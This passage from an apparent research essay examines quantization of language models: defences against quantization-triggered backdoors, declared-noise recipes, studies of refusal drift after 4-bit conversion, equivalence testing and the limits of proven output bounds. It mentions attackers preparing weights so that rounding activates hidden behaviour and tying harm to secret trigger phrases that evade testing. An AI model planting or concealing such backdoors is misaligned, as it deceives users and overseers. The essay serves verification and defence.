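These are averages over the eight configurations in which the attack succeeded without a defence. ReQOR does not change the quantized file, but runs an adapter beside it that restores part of what the rounding removed. The small adapter raised average memory use from 2.81 to 2.90 GiB, and the full one raised it to 4.90 GiB. Seo and colleagues did not test ReQOR against an attacker who knows about the defence and designs around it.

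A defence that alters the weights or the rounding violates the one-output condition, because the defended file doesn't match the canonical result. Noise of 0.001 would change about 15% of the codes in a Q4_K tensor with a typical step of 0.0054, far more than the 0.2% of altered weights that Liu and Tsai's statistical test flags as tampering. The file that does match is the one the attacker prepared for, since a predictable conversion is easier to exploit as well as easier to verify.

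The publisher can resolve the conflict by declaring the defence as an extra step in the recipe:

**Q = T(N(W, z), R, C, M; E)**

Here N adds noise generated from a seed z, and the manifest records z, the amount of noise and the exact generator. The conversion then has one correct output again, though it differs from plain llama.cpp's output.

If the seed z is a random value that a public service releases after the developer has committed to W, an attacker can't predict z and prepare W to survive that noise, and a cheating quantizer can't try thousands of seeds and keep the file they like best. The generator also has to give the same bits on every machine. Common formulas for Gaussian noise use logarithms and cosines, which can differ in the last digit between maths libraries, so it would be safer to draw the noise from a fixed table of integers. The noise can be public even if the weights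 are secret, and the circuit only has to add a known number to each weight and check any rounding that follows.

Other defences need different records. With ReQOR, Q keeps its canonical hash and the adapter becomes a second file with its own manifest. Anyone who has W, Q and one of the adapter's two matrices can recompute the other with a single matrix product, up to ordinary rounding differences. QuantGuard is harder to declare because it chooses the roundings through iterative optimization, which may be as hard to repeat as GPTQ. The publisher could list every changed rounding, but attesting the run is more promising, because a verifier who accepts any such list would also accept deliberate edits.

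### Ordinary drift

Quantization can change a model's behaviour even without an attack. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 versions of six models, the largest with about 7 billion weights. In nine of them, text quality stayed within 2 points of the baseline or improved, while the model refused harmful requests at least 12 points less often. Seven of those nine were among the 11 versions made with AWQ or GPTQ. The worst was a GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by 8. For llama.cpp's formats from Q4_K_M up to Q8_0, an AI judge found no change in refusal above 3 points.

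Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that 4-bit quantization can make a model either more or less likely to comply with harmful requests. When the researcher forced answers to begin with a few compliant words, a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 6.2 percentage points more often than the original, according to an AI judge. The increase was 19.4 points by human labels, with a wide margin of error. A 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 3B complied 10.3 points less often than the original with jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's refusals. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not simply become better at recognizing harm. Another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, did not shift either model's behaviour.

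Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. Shuffled copies of the rounding error and random noise of equal size moved the refusal rate by a few points in either direction, but the average change was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real error reversed the shift, and scaling the error up or down changed the shift almost in proportion. The effect therefore came from the particular errors in that file. Kadadekar's AWQ version of Llama 3.2 3B refused 23 points less often, whereas Kaya found that a different 4-bit version of the same model refused more often. The two studies also used different prompts, but nobody could have predicted either result from the label "4-bit".

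Changes in one ability don't predict changes in another either. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, found that 4-bit integer rounding made Qwen3-4B comply with 54% of requests to deceive, up from 43%, while its score on a truthfulness test barely changed. Its compliance with unsafe requests rose from 14.7% to 19.0%, but the difference is only 13 answers out of 300 and could be chance. The 1.7B model's compliance with unsafe requests rose from 57% to 78%, but much of this may not be real help with harmful tasks, because 42% of the answers had degenerated into repeated text.

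According to the survey of earlier work in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), training a model for its low-bit format (quantization-aware training) tends to weaken safety, while results for rounding after training are mixed.

### What tests and bounds can guarantee

There are several ways to get evidence about Q itself, and they answer different questions.

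| Evidence | What it establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of Q | How Q behaves on the test inputs | Rare triggers and inputs unlike the tests |
| Equivalence test of W and Q | Their average scores differ by less than a declared margin, with a known error rate | Opposite changes that cancel out, and harms the test doesn't measure |
| Proven bound on the outputs | W and Q stay within a set distance on every input covered | Any harm that W already does |

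**Testing the served file** was the first recommendation of the 2024 attack study, and it easily catches the attacks above if the tests cover the right harm. A few prompts are enough to expose a model that mentions McDonald's in 77% of its answers, but rarer faults need more tests. If Q gives no bad answer to 3,000 randomly chosen prompts, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on prompts of that kind is below about 1 in 1,000. An attacker can keep the failure rate well below that by tying the harm to a secret phrase.

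**An equivalence test** supports the stronger claim that Q is as good as W. Publishers often make this claim because two benchmark scores are close, but models with close scores can still differ on many answers. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared GPTQ and AWQ versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 school maths problems. Their scores differed by 0.58 points, but 9.1% of the answers changed from right to wrong between one version and the other, and 8.5% changed from wrong to right. Across 1,707 published comparisons, the share of changed answers (the *churn*) was typically about five times the difference in scores.

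Singh's method starts with a margin m that the publisher declares in advance, such as 2 points. The test then has to show that the true difference lies inside the margin. This is harder than failing to find a difference, which any small test can do. If the two models disagree on a share p of the items, the number of items needed is about

**n = 8.56 · p / m²**

This gives an 80% chance of certifying two models that are equal, and at most a 5% chance of certifying two whose scores differ by the margin or more. On MMLU, p is typically 0.14, so a margin of 2 points requires about 3,000 questions and a margin of 1 point about 12,000. Singh gives lower figures, 2,164 and 8,656, based on a factor of 6.18, which gives only about a 60% chance of certifying two equal models.

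Safety tests often have too few prompts to show that a conversion left behaviour nearly unchanged. In Kaya's forced-start test, the judge's labels for Qwen2.5-3B and its 4-bit version differed on 18% of 562 prompts. At that rate, it takes about 620 prompts to show that the two versions' safety scores differ by less than 5 percentage points, and about 3,850 to show that they differ by less than 2.

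Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None came with a declared margin or the individual answers a reader would need to check the claim. Singh proposes that publishers declare a margin, run the paired test, report the churn, give the required sample size and release the answers. Such a certificate should include the hash of Q as well as its recipe, because in five of eight comparisons, drawing a different calibration sample from the same collection reversed which of GPTQ and AWQ scored higher.

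A proven bound would cover every input in a stated range, including untested ones. QEBVerif, a 2023 method, computes such bounds for quantization error, but its experiments used small networks, such as classifiers of handwritten digits. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026) checks exact agreement for an even smaller network, comparing all 19,683 possible settings of a 3 × 3 matrix of three-valued weights on all 125 allowed inputs. It offers no such guarantee for a whole language model.

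A rough calculation shows why bounds on output error are hard to scale. Take one row of 4,096 weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, a quantization step of 0.0054, and inputs between −1 and 1. Rounding errors average a quarter of a step, or 0.00135. If every input is 1 or −1 and its sign matches that of the corresponding error, the row's output changes by about 5.5. With random signs, the output itself is typically about 1.3. The bound is several times larger than the signal after a single row, and a language model has dozens of layers. Tighter methods can exclude inputs that never occur, but this requires a proof that those inputs are impossible.

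Even a small bound on how much conversion changes each token's score may not guarantee the same text. If the two most likely next tokens have scores of 5.0 and 4.8, the bound has to be below 0.1 to rule out a different choice, and one different token can change the rest of the answer.

The proof also has to use the server's arithmetic. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found small changes to certain images that altered an image classifier's output, even though a verification program had ruled out any such change. The program had missed them because its arithmetic did not match the rounding in the software that ran the network. Jia and Rinard recommend modelling that rounding correctly or using quantized networks that avoid floating-point arithmetic altogether. Running a GGUF file in llama.cpp still involves floating-point arithmetic,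 because llama.cpp multiplies the file's integer codes by floating-point scales.

### Is the derivation proof still worth having?

If Q needs its own tests, a sceptic could reasonably ask why anyone should also prove where it came from. Users care about what the model does, and an honest conversion of a bad checkpoint will pass the proof. The tests will already catch a dishonest conversion that causes visible harm. A hash of Q and some evidence of which file the server runs are enough to confirm that the company serves the file it tested, and neither this check nor the tests require W.

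This argument is right about behaviour that tests can measure. But some claims about a model concern its history. A developer may have promised to leave certain data out of training, or a regulator may want to know how much computing power the training used. No test of Q can establish such facts, because two files with identical test results can come from different training runs. A proof of training ties these facts to a commitment to W, and only a proof of the conversion carries them over to Q.

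The history also helps with harms that tests are likely to miss. A derivation proof rules out the quantizer as the source of a hidden backdoor, as long as the recipe, the importance matrix and the metadata are sound. That leaves W as the possible source, and its training record may show an unexplained round of fine-tuning. The 2024 and 2025 attacks both needed such a round. Someone still has to read the record and recognize the problem, and the proof helps much less if the checkpoint has no training record.

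Whether a derivation proof is worthwhile also depends on the effort it takes. With public weights, re-deriving a file takes minutes and is worth doing even for a modest gain in trust. With secret weights, proving simple rounding for a 7B model would take an estimated 5 to 12 hours on one graphics card, plus the work of building a circuit that doesn't yet exist. A company that makes no claims about its training would do better to spend that effort on testing Q. A company that relies on such claims needs both the derivation proof and the tests.
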